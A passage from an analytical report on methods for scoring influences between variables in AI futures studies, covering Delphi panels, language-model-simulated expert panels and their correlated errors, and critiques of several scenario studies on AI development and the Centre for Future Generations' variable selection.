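Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Suppose the errors of *n* experts are equally large on average and every pair of experts has the same error correlation *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. Ten experts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and about 1.8 if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even thousands of experts would be equivalent to no more than two. If everyone on a panel has worked at companies that succeeded by training larger models, they may all overrate the importance of compute, and adding more of their colleagues would hardly help.

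### Asking only about direct effects

A usable question might read: "Suppose public opinion about AI changed a great deal, while every other variable on the list stayed the same. How much would AI research change over the next five years: not at all, slightly, moderately or strongly?" The other variables are held fixed to exclude indirect effects, such as public opinion affecting research through regulation. The time limit stops one expert from answering about next year and another about 2050.

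Rowe and Wright advise using balanced wording and short definitions, and avoiding emotive or irrelevant language. A question about how badly "heavy-handed" regulation would damage research goes against this advice and would probably get higher scores than a neutral one.

Scoring an indirect effect as direct counts it twice, which can distort the ranking considerably. In the six-variable example, the shortest route from public opinion to AI research passes through regulation. If the panel also entered a direct arrow from public opinion to AI research, public opinion would rise from fourth place to second at path length five, with 83 paths against 90 for AI research and 80 for incidents.

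The arrow might still be correct, so the organiser should record a reason for each score. If the reason is "Voters would demand stricter rules", the effect runs through regulation and the panel should delete the arrow. If the reason is "Fewer graduates would want to work in the field", the effect is direct, because recruitment isn't on the list. Written reasons also help whoever updates the matrix, since a new law may invalidate only some of them.

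Experts can score alone or together. Discussion exposes misunderstandings, but it also gives confident speakers more weight. In the nominal group technique, people make their own estimates, discuss them and then make final estimates alone. An organiser could adapt this by having the panel discuss only the pairs they scored differently.

### How much work it takes

A list of *n* variables requires *n*(*n* − 1) judgements, because each variable can act on all the others. Twenty-five variables require 600 judgements, which take ten hours at a minute each. Doubling the list to 50 raises this to 2,450 judgements and nearly 41 hours.

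Arcade and colleagues describe a seminar schedule for large matrices. The whole panel spends a morning scoring about five variables, so that everyone learns to apply the scale the same way. Two subgroups then each take half the list and spend a day and a half scoring the pairs within it. Finally, everyone meets for one or two days to score the pairs that connect the halves. With 70 variables split evenly, 2,450 pairs connect the halves, so even two eight-hour days would give the panel less than 24 seconds for each.

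For many pairs, the panel will quickly agree that there is no influence. But the ranking is most sensitive to whether an arrow exists, and a tired panel may miss an unfamiliar one. A full study, from the first list to the final ranking, takes three to six months. An organiser can save time by giving each expert only the rows they know, but then one expert may call an influence "strong" that another would call "average". Having several experts score a few of the same rows would at least reveal such differences.

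### Delphi and its record

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. It originated at RAND, an American research organisation, which dates it to the late 1940s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind them. The experts then revise their answers. After several rounds, usually two to four, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers as the group's judgement. For an influence matrix, the first round could collect suggestions for variables and later rounds the scores.

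Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), compared Delphi with averaging the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It also outperformed ordinary group discussion in five studies and did worse in one, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures such as the nominal group technique.

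Many of those studies used students in place of experts and asked them questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Some also gave participants only averages, without reasons. Rowe and Wright concede that, on a harsh reading, the studies tested different techniques under one name. In an experiment of their own, participants who received other people's reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received averages, but their changes were more likely to improve accuracy.

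In an older experiment they cite, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own field, but less accurate on other questions. This is more worrying for influence matrices because most pairs in an AI matrix lie at least partly outside each expert's field, so extra rounds could make some scores worse.

Few researchers have checked Delphi forecasts over the long term. Koessler and Schuett found only one such study, which covered 30 years of the mental health profession in the United States. The panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, and for those it estimated the timing to within about one to five years. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) reports a similar result for 31 scenarios that 50 professionals assessed in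 1987. About 80% of the predictions were correct, and the errors tended to be predictions of things that didn't happen.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 14 of the 18 scenarios occurred, someone who predicted all 18 would have matched the panel. The two follow-ups also concern neighbouring professions, and Parente took part in both. In another field, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast (*Should we trust the oracle?*). The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

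All of this evidence concerns forecasts, not influence scores. A forecast that a company will release a certain model by June can be checked in July, but no later event will show whether a score of 3 for rivalry's effect on compute supply was right. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, including the versions that use probabilities.

They do mention a judgement that resembles an influence score. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, professional forecasters told the company that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. Checking that claim would require knowing how competitors would have behaved if the launch date had been different. Evidence from past cases can make such a claim more or less credible, but no single outcome can show whether it is true.

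Researchers can more easily test whether the scores are consistent. They could give the same list and glossary to two separate panels, or to one panel twice a few months apart, and compare which cells contain arrows. If two competent panels drew very different arrows, the ranking would depend largely on who was invited. Godet warns that even a consensus can be a collective mistake, so matching arrows wouldn't show that the panels were right.

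### Combining scores that differ

Suppose half the panel scores an influence 3 and the other half scores it 0. The mean and median are both 1.5, between weak and average, which nobody on the panel believes. If six of 11 experts choose 3 and the other five choose 0, the median is 3, but it drops to 0 if one of the six switches to 0. Means work better when the experts differ only by a point or so, and medians limit the effect of one outlying answer.

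Averaging can also hide a disagreement that affects the final ranking. In the six-variable example, suppose half the panel thinks regulation directly reduces incidents, and the other half thinks it does so only by changing how companies do research. The first camp would enter 1 for the arrow from regulation to incidents and the second would enter 0, so the average is 0.5. This illustrative calculation gives the row sums at path length five, with ranks in brackets:

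| Variable | Camp without the arrow | Camp with the arrow | Averaged matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 61 (1) | 95 (3) | 77.3 (1) |
| Incidents | 56 (2) | 98 (2) | 75.3 (2) |
| Regulation | 45 (3) | 106 (1) | 71.4 (3) |
| Public opinion | 38 (4) | 69 (4) | 52.0 (4) |
| Geopolitics | 34 (5) | 60 (5) | 45.8 (5) |
| Compute | 28 (6) | 40 (6) | 34.0 (6) |

The averaged matrix ranks the variables in the same order as the camp without the arrow, so it does not show that half the panel's judgements put regulation first. Separate matrices for the two camps would show this, and also that both camps agree on the bottom three places.

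Another option is to have the panel discuss the pair until it agrees on a score. This is worthwhile if the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding, but otherwise the agreed score may only reflect who gave way. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have fundamental reasons for disagreeing. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes grading each conclusion as strong, conditional, operational or divergent. A team could grade the cells of an influence matrix in a similar way, using "conditional" where the experts agree that an effect exists only in certain circumstances.

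Making a separate matrix for every combination of answers on the disputed arrows is impractical, since ten disputed arrows would give 1,024 matrices. It's more manageable to group the experts by their overall pattern of answers and make one matrix per group. Two or three groups will often be enough, and the organiser can then check which disputed arrows account for the differences between the groups' rankings.

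### Panels simulated by a language model

Ross and Ross replace the human panel with a language model. In the German energy study that supplied Ross's matrix, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays the role of all five experts, whose fields are policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context.

The simulated workshop has five phases. The model sets the scope and rules, chooses the variables and defines three states for each. It then fills in the CIB matrix and gives each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. Finally, it chooses the starting state of each variable and adds special rules, such as combinations of states to exclude. The simulated experts are instructed to be critical and not to agree too quickly. Each must give a position and reasons, and the model records any dissent before stating one agreed outcome.

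With 15 variables, the fourth phase requires 1,890 scores, each with a confidence level, which is far more than most human panels would tolerate. Ross and Ross say the process takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to extend. They also keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so readers can look up the reasoning for any score. Human workshops rarely keep such a record or document dissent.

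A second simulated workshop, with ten stakeholders such as industry, unions and environmental groups, chooses one pathway to 2050 from those the CIB calculation produces. A third, with three modelling experts, turns the chosen pathway into numbers such as carbon prices. The pathway reaches net-zero emissions, but this is little evidence of what the stakeholders would want, because the model had instructions to prefer such pathways.

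Ross and Ross compare their approach with human panels on cost, speed and transparency, but not on the judgements themselves. No human panel scored the same variables, so nobody knows how many of the 1,890 scores German energy experts would accept. Ross and Ross also don't report whether a second run would choose the same variables and give similar scores, or whether high-confidence scores are more reliable than the others. The 10,000 simulated pathways don't answer these questions, because they all start from the same workshop's judgements.

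*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions recent work in which simulated experts' risk estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. Some participants still worried about the lack of empirical validation, and the report recommends using simulated experts only within a structured process such as Delphi. Because this work concerned risk estimates, it doesn't show how well a model can judge whether one variable acts directly on another.

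The main concern is that all the simulated experts share one model's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different developers on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research on different questions. Any group of forecasters will make similar errors when events surprise everyone, so the real gap between models and humans may be smaller. Still, five roles played by one model are unlikely to be more independent than three separate models.

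Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts. That should help a little, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. Choosing the best models may therefore make the panel less diverse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote did not always select that model's answer.

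Repeatability is the strongest argument for simulated panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models as both the experts and the mediator, points out that an analyst can rerun the whole procedure while changing only one thing. In an AI study, the analyst could reword a question, remove the security specialist or split a variable in two, and see which scores change. This is harder with human experts, who would remember their earlier answers. Scores that change with trivial rewording are clearly unreliable, but stable scores may still be wrong. To repeat the work exactly, other researchers would need the same model and instructions. Ross and Ross have published their transcripts and data but not most of their code.

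A simulated panel is most useful as a check on a human one. After the human experts have scored the matrix, an organiser could have a model score it too and ask the experts to reconsider the pairs where their scores differ from the model's. Showing them the model's scores first would save time but might lead them to copy its mistakes.

Experiments with human teams also suggest limiting the model's role. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with AI assistance and some without. The assistance improved the teams' work on a chatbot companion but helped little with a system for allocating donor kidneys, which required deeper expertise. Participants used it more when organising ideas and deciding what to do than when generating ideas. By analogy, a model might do well at merging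 overlapping variables and drafting the glossary, but less well at judging how export controls affect chip production.

### Generating scenarios automatically

Other researchers automate scenario generation without simulating experts. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue that workshops consider too few factors, reflect their participants' biases and take too much effort to repeat whenever conditions change. Their program starts from a description of the actors, their aims and the events that can happen under given conditions. It then searches for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce, without ranking the outcomes by likelihood.

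They checked the results against history. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, the program produced scenarios in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Those five included all three pairs that did so by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. A second case study, on shipping routes, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

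That is a better test than most scenario methods get, although the researchers wrote the program's rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced the rules. The test also compares the scenarios only with events, so it can't show whether experts given the same information in 2021 would have done better. Someone still has to decide which events are possible and what conditions they require. For example, if an analyst studying frontier AI didn't think to include a voluntary pause by a leading developer, no scenario would contain one.

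## What have influence-based studies of AI development found?

Published studies that score influences between the variables of frontier AI are scarce. Two searches of a large preprint server in October 2026 returned only one study that scored influences in AI development at all, and it concerns ethical practices inside companies. Such a narrow search probably missed some work, especially in journals and in languages other than English. Scenario studies are easier to find. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the field for RAND. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work.)

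Three studies are close enough to the subject to compare, although only two of them asked experts how one variable acts on another.

### AI in Iran to 2035

Mohebbi and Torfi (2025), in *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran*, used MICMAC and then CIB to study how AI might develop in Iran by 2035. Their panel of 12 experts included three academics and nine managers or researchers from science parks, innovation centres and start-up accelerators. A literature review and interviews produced 25 candidate variables, and the experts then answered three questionnaires.

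The experts first rated each variable's importance and uncertainty from 1 to 5. Only the 12 variables that averaged above 3 on both were then scored for influence. This cutoff removed legal and ethical frameworks, international sanctions and cybersecurity, so the study can't show that regulation matters little in Iran. It would also have removed any heavy trend, however influential, because the experts would have rated it as predictable.

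In the second questionnaire, respondents rated from 0 to 3 how strongly each of the 12 variables acts on the others. Mohebbi and Torfi plotted the totals for direct influence and dependence and kept six variables. Two of these had high influence and low dependence, and the other four were high on both but more influential than dependent.

| Result | Variables |
|---|---|
| Kept: high influence, low dependence | Technology observatories and accelerators; challenges of technological singularity |
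| Kept: high influence, high dependence | Government policy and support; technology and data infrastructure; geopolitics; AI applications in priority industries |
| Dropped | Skilled workers; jobs and demographic diversity; large-scale investment; emerging technologies and robotics; international competition and bargaining; environmental sustainability |

The matrix is unusually full. The experts entered 33 ones, 38 twos and 51 threes, filling 122 of the 132 cells off the diagonal, or 92%. Arcade and colleagues consider about 20% normal. A matrix of a few broad variables will always be fuller than a matrix of 70, and the six-variable example used earlier is 43% full. Still, 92% suggests that the panel scored many indirect effects as direct, even though the questionnaire defined direct influence.

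When nearly every variable acts on nearly every other, the existence of an arrow doesn't distinguish them, so the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the experts rated each influence 1, 2 or 3. Ranking the variables by longer paths would probably give mostly the same order, because every variable's two-step total would be a weighted sum of nearly the same 11 row sums.

The two variables with high influence and low dependence are both hard to interpret. "Technological singularity" usually means a point at which self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding or control, but in this study its challenges include privacy breaches and the absence of ethical and security frameworks. These challenges overlap heavily with the legal and ethical frameworks removed in the first questionnaire, so the list may still include a form of regulation under another name.

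Many of the panel worked in or near organisations such as observatories and accelerators. They may know better than anyone how much these organisations achieve, but they also have an obvious reason to overrate them. The variable's low dependence is also surprising, because the study's description of its worst state begins with a loss of support.

For the third questionnaire, Mohebbi and Torfi gave five of the six variables a desirable, a static and a critical state. The sixth, singularity, had only a desirable and a critical state, which makes 486 combinations possible. The experts scored how the states affect one another, and ScenarioWizard produced the material for four scenarios.

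| Scenario | Main features | Passes the consistency test? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vacuum | Weak state support, international isolation, skilled workers leaving | Yes |
| AI Renaissance | Strong state support, modern infrastructure, foreign partnerships | Yes |
| AI Mirage | Patchy policies, with progress concentrated in the largest cities | No |
| AI Transactions | Moderate state support, with growth through international cooperation | No |

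In the written scenarios, all six variables go well in the Renaissance and badly in the Vacuum. CIB will produce this pair whenever experts judge that good states support other good states and bad states support other bad ones. If every good state promotes every other good state and hinders the alternatives, the combination of six good states passes the test whether the individual scores are 1 or 3. The result usefully confirms that the panel thinks the variables rise and fall together, but it doesn't depend on the finer judgements in the matrix.

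Mohebbi and Torfi call the Vacuum the most probable scenario, partly because it has the largest weight in ScenarioWizard. The weight reflects how many starting combinations lead to a scenario, so it isn't a probability. They also cite present conditions, such as the lack of a national strategy. That is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but it comes from their knowledge of Iran and doesn't depend on the calculation.

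Their preferred path, AI Transactions, is harder to reconcile with the matrix. They present it as a realistic course between the status quo and an ideal, but it fails the consistency test, which they attribute to conflicting states such as stronger government support alongside scattered growth in infrastructure. Iran might still spend some years in this combination. But the panel's judgements imply continuing pressure to move to another state, so anyone planning for 2035 would need to identify what keeps the combination in place.

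We can learn very little about the frontier from this ranking, because it describes Iran, which relies on imported technology and faces sanctions. No variable represents what the world's leading models can do, presumably because Iranian decisions barely affect it. "Government policy and support" mostly means funding and coordination, whereas a government that hosts a leading developer also has to decide whether to restrict it. Geopolitics ranks high because it determines whether Iran can obtain technology and partners. It would plausibly rank high in a frontier study too, but there the reason would be that it may determine how fast leading states build AI.

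The panel's scores also give geopolitics above-average dependence, which would mean that the other Iranian variables strongly shape it. This is odd, because foreign governments decide on sanctions. Mohebbi and Torfi suggest that other developing countries could adapt their model. A country with similar constraints might be able to reuse the list of variables, but a new panel would have to score them.

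### Four futures for high-level AI

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) is much closer to the subject of frontier AI. It divides the subject into 14 dimensions, which correspond to variables. Six concern the technology, including its capability, how widely it spreads and how fast the transition to advanced AI happens. Three cover race dynamics and risks, and five cover who develops the technology, where, and under what controls. Each dimension has three or four conditions, or states. The paper gives the number of conditions as 47, but its results list 46, and its total of 15,116,544 combinations also matches 46.

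The researchers recruited respondents from AI companies, universities, government and online AI alignment forums, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on what impact it would have on society and security if it occurred. Respondents also rated their own expertise, and those who reported only basic knowledge gave much more scattered answers than the rest.

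Kilian and colleagues call their method general morphological analysis, which lists all combinations of states and discards those that are impossible. This description is more accurate than cross-impact analysis, because the researchers told respondents to judge each condition independently and didn't ask how one would affect another. The study does resemble cross-impact analysis in that the researchers then set every condition against every other in a large matrix. It also departs from the usual procedure for general morphological analysis, in which a group discusses which states can coexist.

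The researchers filled each cell of the matrix by averaging the ratings of its two conditions. AGI has an impact rating of 0.74 and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race towards advanced AI, has 0.50, so the pair scores about 0.6. Averaging doesn't measure whether two conditions are compatible. For example, the study defines "decentralized" as advanced AI being widely available through open-source networks, while its arms race involves governments starting to control access. Their likelihood ratings are 0.49 and 0.67, which average 0.58. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening would be at most 0.49, and much lower if each tends to prevent the other.

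An algorithm called k-means then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores. The analyst chooses the number of groups, so the data didn't determine that there would be four futures. Kilian and colleagues assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a scenario for each group:

- *Balancing Act*: AI improves slowly, countries turn inward and misuse is the main danger. Advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
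- *Accelerating Change*: several leading companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt. Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many connected AI systems, also in 20 to 40 years.
- *Emergence*: an arms race and a sudden takeoff produce a single, centralised advanced system within 20 years. The respondents' ratings make this the least likely future and the one with the greatest impact.

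The algorithm groups conditions by score, so a scenario can combine conditions that have little to do with each other. *Emergence*, for instance, takes place in Asia, although respondents rated the United States and Europe as the more likely origin of advanced AI (0.78 against 0.54). The algorithm probably grouped an Asian origin with the other high-impact conditions because its impact rating was 0.66, against 0.20 for a Western origin. This could happen even if no respondent thought a sudden takeoff was more likely in Asia. Kilian and colleagues notice a similar combination in *Accelerating Change*, where governance is fairly good despite a hostile international climate, and welcome it as unusual.

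They calculate correlations among the ratings to find links between variables. The correlation is 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer, and −0.9 between accelerants (developments that speed up progress) and international governance. They conclude from these figures that eight to ten conditions have a disproportionate influence on the others. Correlations can't support that conclusion because they are the same in both directions, so they can't distinguish a variable that drives the system from one that responds to it. Ratings may also move together because more worried respondents give high scores to everything alarming. An influence matrix avoids both problems because it records effects instead of levels of concern, with a separate rating for each direction.

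The likelihood ratings make the study only partly free of probabilities, and they don't work well as probabilities either. The ratings for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43. These add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 1. The survey's date ranges overlap by a few years, but not nearly enough to explain the excess. The ratings do show which conditions respondents found more plausible, but the paper often reports them as percentages, which could lead readers to treat them as forecasts. They also date from 2022, and people's expectations of AI have changed a great deal since then.

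The impact ratings also need careful reading, because a high score seems to mean harm or disruption. Strong international governance scores only 0.15 and cooperation between countries 0.13, presumably because respondents expected them to cause little of either, not because they thought a working treaty would make no difference.

The difference in impact rating between a variable's best and worst states is a more useful measure. The following calculation uses the published averages but isn't part of the study.

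| Variable | Lowest impact | Highest impact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Cooperation, 0.13 | Arms race, 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Speed of transition | Slow, 0.20 | Fast, 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Companies' safety standards | Strong, 0.12 | Declining, 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Type of developer | Coalition of states, 0.15 | Company or research institution, 0.77 | 0.62 |
| International governance | Strong, 0.15 | Weak, 0.73 | 0.58 |
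| Time until advanced AI | Over 40 years, 0.34 | Under 20 years, 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Capability | Network of AI systems, 0.32 | AGI, 0.74 | 0.42 |

By this measure, relations between competitors matter more than how soon advanced AI arrives or how capable it is. This fits the common view that the same technology would be far more dangerous in an arms race. But the survey's wording contributed to the result. It defined an arms race as a world where AI is militarised and conflict is more likely, so anyone who accepted the definition would have to rate its impact as high. The table also shows only effects on society, so readers can't tell from it whether race dynamics change safety standards or safety standards change race dynamics.

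### Ethical practices inside companies

Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, study a much smaller system. From a review of academic and industry literature, they identified 20 "motivators", meaning measures or concerns that could encourage companies to develop AI ethically. They also surveyed practitioners, receiving 156 complete responses, and sorted the motivators into eight categories. Ten experts then judged, yes or no, whether each category affects each of the others. The analysis uses the reachability version of MICMAC, which counts how many categories each one can reach.

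| Category | Driving power | Dependence power | Cluster according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 7 | 2 | Independent |
| Coordination | 6 | 2 | Independent |
| Project administration | 5 | 5 | Linkage |
| Standards | 5 | 5 | Linkage |
| Technology | 5 | 4 | Not stated |
| Knowledge integration | 3 | 1 | Autonomous |
| Stakeholders | 2 | 8 | Independent |
| Strategy | 2 | 8 | Independent |

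"Independent" categories are supposed to have strong driving power and weak dependence, like the determinant variables in Godet's version. Stakeholders and strategy, in the last two rows, have the lowest driving power and the highest possible dependence, yet the abstract and the discussion both list them among the categories that drive the rest. Elsewhere the paper describes them as fully dependent on the other categories, which matches the numbers. A manager who read only the abstract would start with two categories that, by the experts' judgements, mostly reflect what happens in the others.

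The driving power of coordination contains a smaller error. Coordination acts on human resources, which acts on project administration, which acts on technology. Coordination therefore reaches technology in three steps, but the published matrix has a 0 for that pair. The corrected driving power is 7, the same as that of human resources.

Counting paths as Godet does breaks the tie. In an illustrative calculation from the experts' original yes-or-no answers, the row sums at path length five are 61 for human resources, 38 for coordination, 33 for project administration, 32 for standards and 19 for technology. The other three categories have 1 each. Human resources and coordination are at the top under both formulas.

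The results depend on what the categories contain. "Human resources" consists of two management decisions, appointing someone responsible for ethical AI and building diverse teams. It makes sense that these come before most other work. "Coordination" is an odder mix that includes both communication with users and the erosion of privacy. If an expert says that coordination affects strategy, it isn't clear which of these they mean.

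Akbar and colleagues also ask the ten experts to rate the individual motivators, using a method that ranks options by how close they come to an ideal. Creating a governance body to hold people accountable ranks among the highest, although it belongs to the stakeholders category, which has almost no driving power. Both results can be right because a measure can be valuable for its own effects without changing much else. Influence rankings will tend to undervalue such measures.

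### Comparing the rankings

The studies' findings seem to conflict on two important variables, governance and skilled people. Governance ranks near the top in the Iran study and has a large effect in Kilian and colleagues' ratings, but it belongs to one of the weakest categories in the study of companies. Skilled people rank first in the study of companies, but in the Iran study they are among the variables that the others influence.

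| Study | Basis of comparison | What comes out high | What comes out low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohebbi and Torfi | Direct influence on 11 other variables | Government support, infrastructure, geopolitics, accelerators, singularity challenges, applications in industry | Skilled workers, jobs |
| Kilian and colleagues | Difference in impact on society between best and worst states | Race dynamics, speed of transition, companies' safety standards | Capability, timing |
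| Akbar and colleagues | Number of other categories reached | Human resources, coordination | Stakeholders, strategy |

Most of the disagreement comes from using the same labels for different things. Governance means state funding in the first study, treaties and safety standards in the second, and an internal company board in the third. Iran's skilled workers respond to salaries, funding and the chance to emigrate, so a high dependence is plausible. The human resources category covers decisions that managers make near the start of a project, so the two results are compatible.

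The agreements between the studies are about as weak as evidence as the disagreements. Relations between states rank high in the two studies that include them, but in one the panel was thinking about a country's access to foreign technology, and in the other the survey included conflict in the definition. The three studies also measure different things, so even identical rankings wouldn't have confirmed one another.

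No two panels scored the same list, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the experts' beliefs. A better comparison would give the same list and glossary to panels in, for example, the United States, China and Iran, and ask all three about direct influence on the same outcome. If they still ranked geopolitics differently, the difference would have to come from the panels themselves.

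None of the three studies treats the supply of chips and data centres as a variable of its own. Mohebbi and Torfi combine computing with data and communications networks under infrastructure. Kilian and colleagues include a "compute overhang", but by this they mean a new algorithm suddenly making better use of existing hardware, and their list has no state in which chips are scarce. In none of the studies did experts score compute supply, regulation and rivalry between states against one another, so the results can't show which of the three shapes frontier AI most.

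## How do scenario projects on advanced AI choose their variables, and have the choices lasted?

People who write scenarios about advanced AI also have to choose variables, because each one they add at least doubles the number of combinations. The teams discussed here chose theirs without scoring an influence matrix, and some deliberately set aside variables that structural analysis would probably rank highly.

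### Cutting 25 variables to nine

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 "parameters" for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), though the published list contains only 22. It chose them for "decision relevance", meaning that a change in the variable would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement.

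A variable can pass that test without influencing much. A government might rewrite its budget if AI caused mass unemployment, even if unemployment had no effect on how AI develops.

The team then cut the list to nine variables, using "causal independence" as the criterion. They wanted variables in the middle of the causal chain, neither too abstract nor too derivative, so that each would add its own variation to the scenarios. Each variable has two states, and the table summarises what counts as "yes".

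| Variable kept | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps and roughly match people on tests of such work |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
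| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when people can no longer check their work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
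| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most powerful models |

CFG removed three variables as "downstream" because they mostly follow from others. The three were rapid uptake of AI, job losses, and AI strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It removed another ten as "upstream" because they matter mainly through their effects on other variables. Six of the ten are below.

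| Variable removed as upstream | What it affects, according to the project |
|---|---|
| An end to the chip shortage | Automated AI research |
| A way past the "data wall" (the limited supply of good training text) | Automated AI research |
| A global economic crisis | Automated AI research, through funding |
| A Chinese move on Taiwan that disrupts chip supplies | The world economy, compute and the chance of an arms race |
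| Information security at AI companies | Open-weight models and China's distance from the US |
| Public backlash against AI | Continued scaling and the chance of an international agreement |

Structural analysis is designed to find variables like these. In a study using Godet's method, a Taiwan disruption with three separate effects would be a strong candidate for a determinant.

CFG's reason still makes sense for its purpose. If a chip shortage matters only because it delays automated research, a variable for automated research already covers the shortage's effect. Keeping both variables would produce pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in why the automation did or didn't happen.

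The argument is weaker when a variable acts through several routes. A data wall and an invasion of Taiwan could both prevent automated research, but the resulting worlds would have little else in common. Leaving the cause off the list of variables also leaves out a place to intervene, because a government can influence chip supply or information security more easily than it can decide whether AI research becomes automated.

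The nine remaining variables aren't independent either, by the project's own account. A large American lead could reduce the pressure towards an arms race. A clear front-runner would have more time to work on alignment. Powerful open-weight models would make misuse more likely and limit how far one developer could pull ahead. An influence matrix would have recorded these links. Without one, the team could say only that it had made the nine variables as independent as it could.

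### Pruning 512 combinations

Nine yes-or-no variables give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team reduced them by morphological analysis. Kilian and colleagues also claimed to use this method, but unlike them, this team judged which states could coexist. They discarded pairs and triplets of states that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, so they didn't have to read all 512 combinations. They published four rules.

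| States ruled out together | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Misalignment is less dangerous without highly capable AI, so alignment matters less |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The first two can't both be true while companies lead AI development |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | Open-weight models without large-scale misuse are less relevant to policy |
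| US–China rivalry, no automated research | Governments wouldn't race without the rapid gains that automated research brings |

Working with pairs saves a great deal of effort because ruling out one pair of states removes a quarter of all combinations. The four rules together leave 210 of the 512 combinations, by an illustrative calculation that isn't part of the project. The rules allow five combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry, three of open-weight models and guardrails, and seven of the front-runner, US lead and agreement. Useful agents can be present or absent in each case, which gives 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210.

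CFG's rule about open-weight models doesn't match its explanation. CFG says it left out cases where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, which would mean excluding those models when guardrails are adequate. The rule as written excludes them when guardrails are inadequate, which removes the misuse scenarios the team wanted to keep. Correcting the rule leaves the total at 210 combinations but replaces 70 of them with 70 others. Even the corrected rule is a poor fit, because the guardrails variable covers closed models and biological design tools, not open-weight models.

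The rule about the front-runner has a similar mismatch. The list of variables defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the rule describes it as at least a year. If the lead is at least a year, it is compatible with an American front-runner, and there is no reason to rule anything out. If the lead is less than a year, the rule makes sense for an American front-runner but wrongly excludes a Chinese one. With a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone, the US lead would still count as less than a year, because the leading American developer would be behind.

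The alignment rule works only for merging near-duplicate worlds. Taken literally, it deletes every world with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, including the real world at the time the team was writing. The team can't have meant to delete all such worlds, because one of its final scenarios describes a plateau in AI progress.

These may be slips in the write-up, and there is no sign that they changed the published scenarios. But because of them, another team couldn't reproduce the selection from the published rules. They also show how much a single pair can matter in a study with few variables.

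A more serious problem with excluding rivalry without automated research involves Taiwan, one of the variables removed earlier. According to CFG, a Chinese move on Taiwan would hold back compute and make a US–China arms race more likely. It would therefore push the world towards intense rivalry without automated research, which the rule discards as unrealistic. A team that had kept Taiwan on its list would probably have noticed this conflict.

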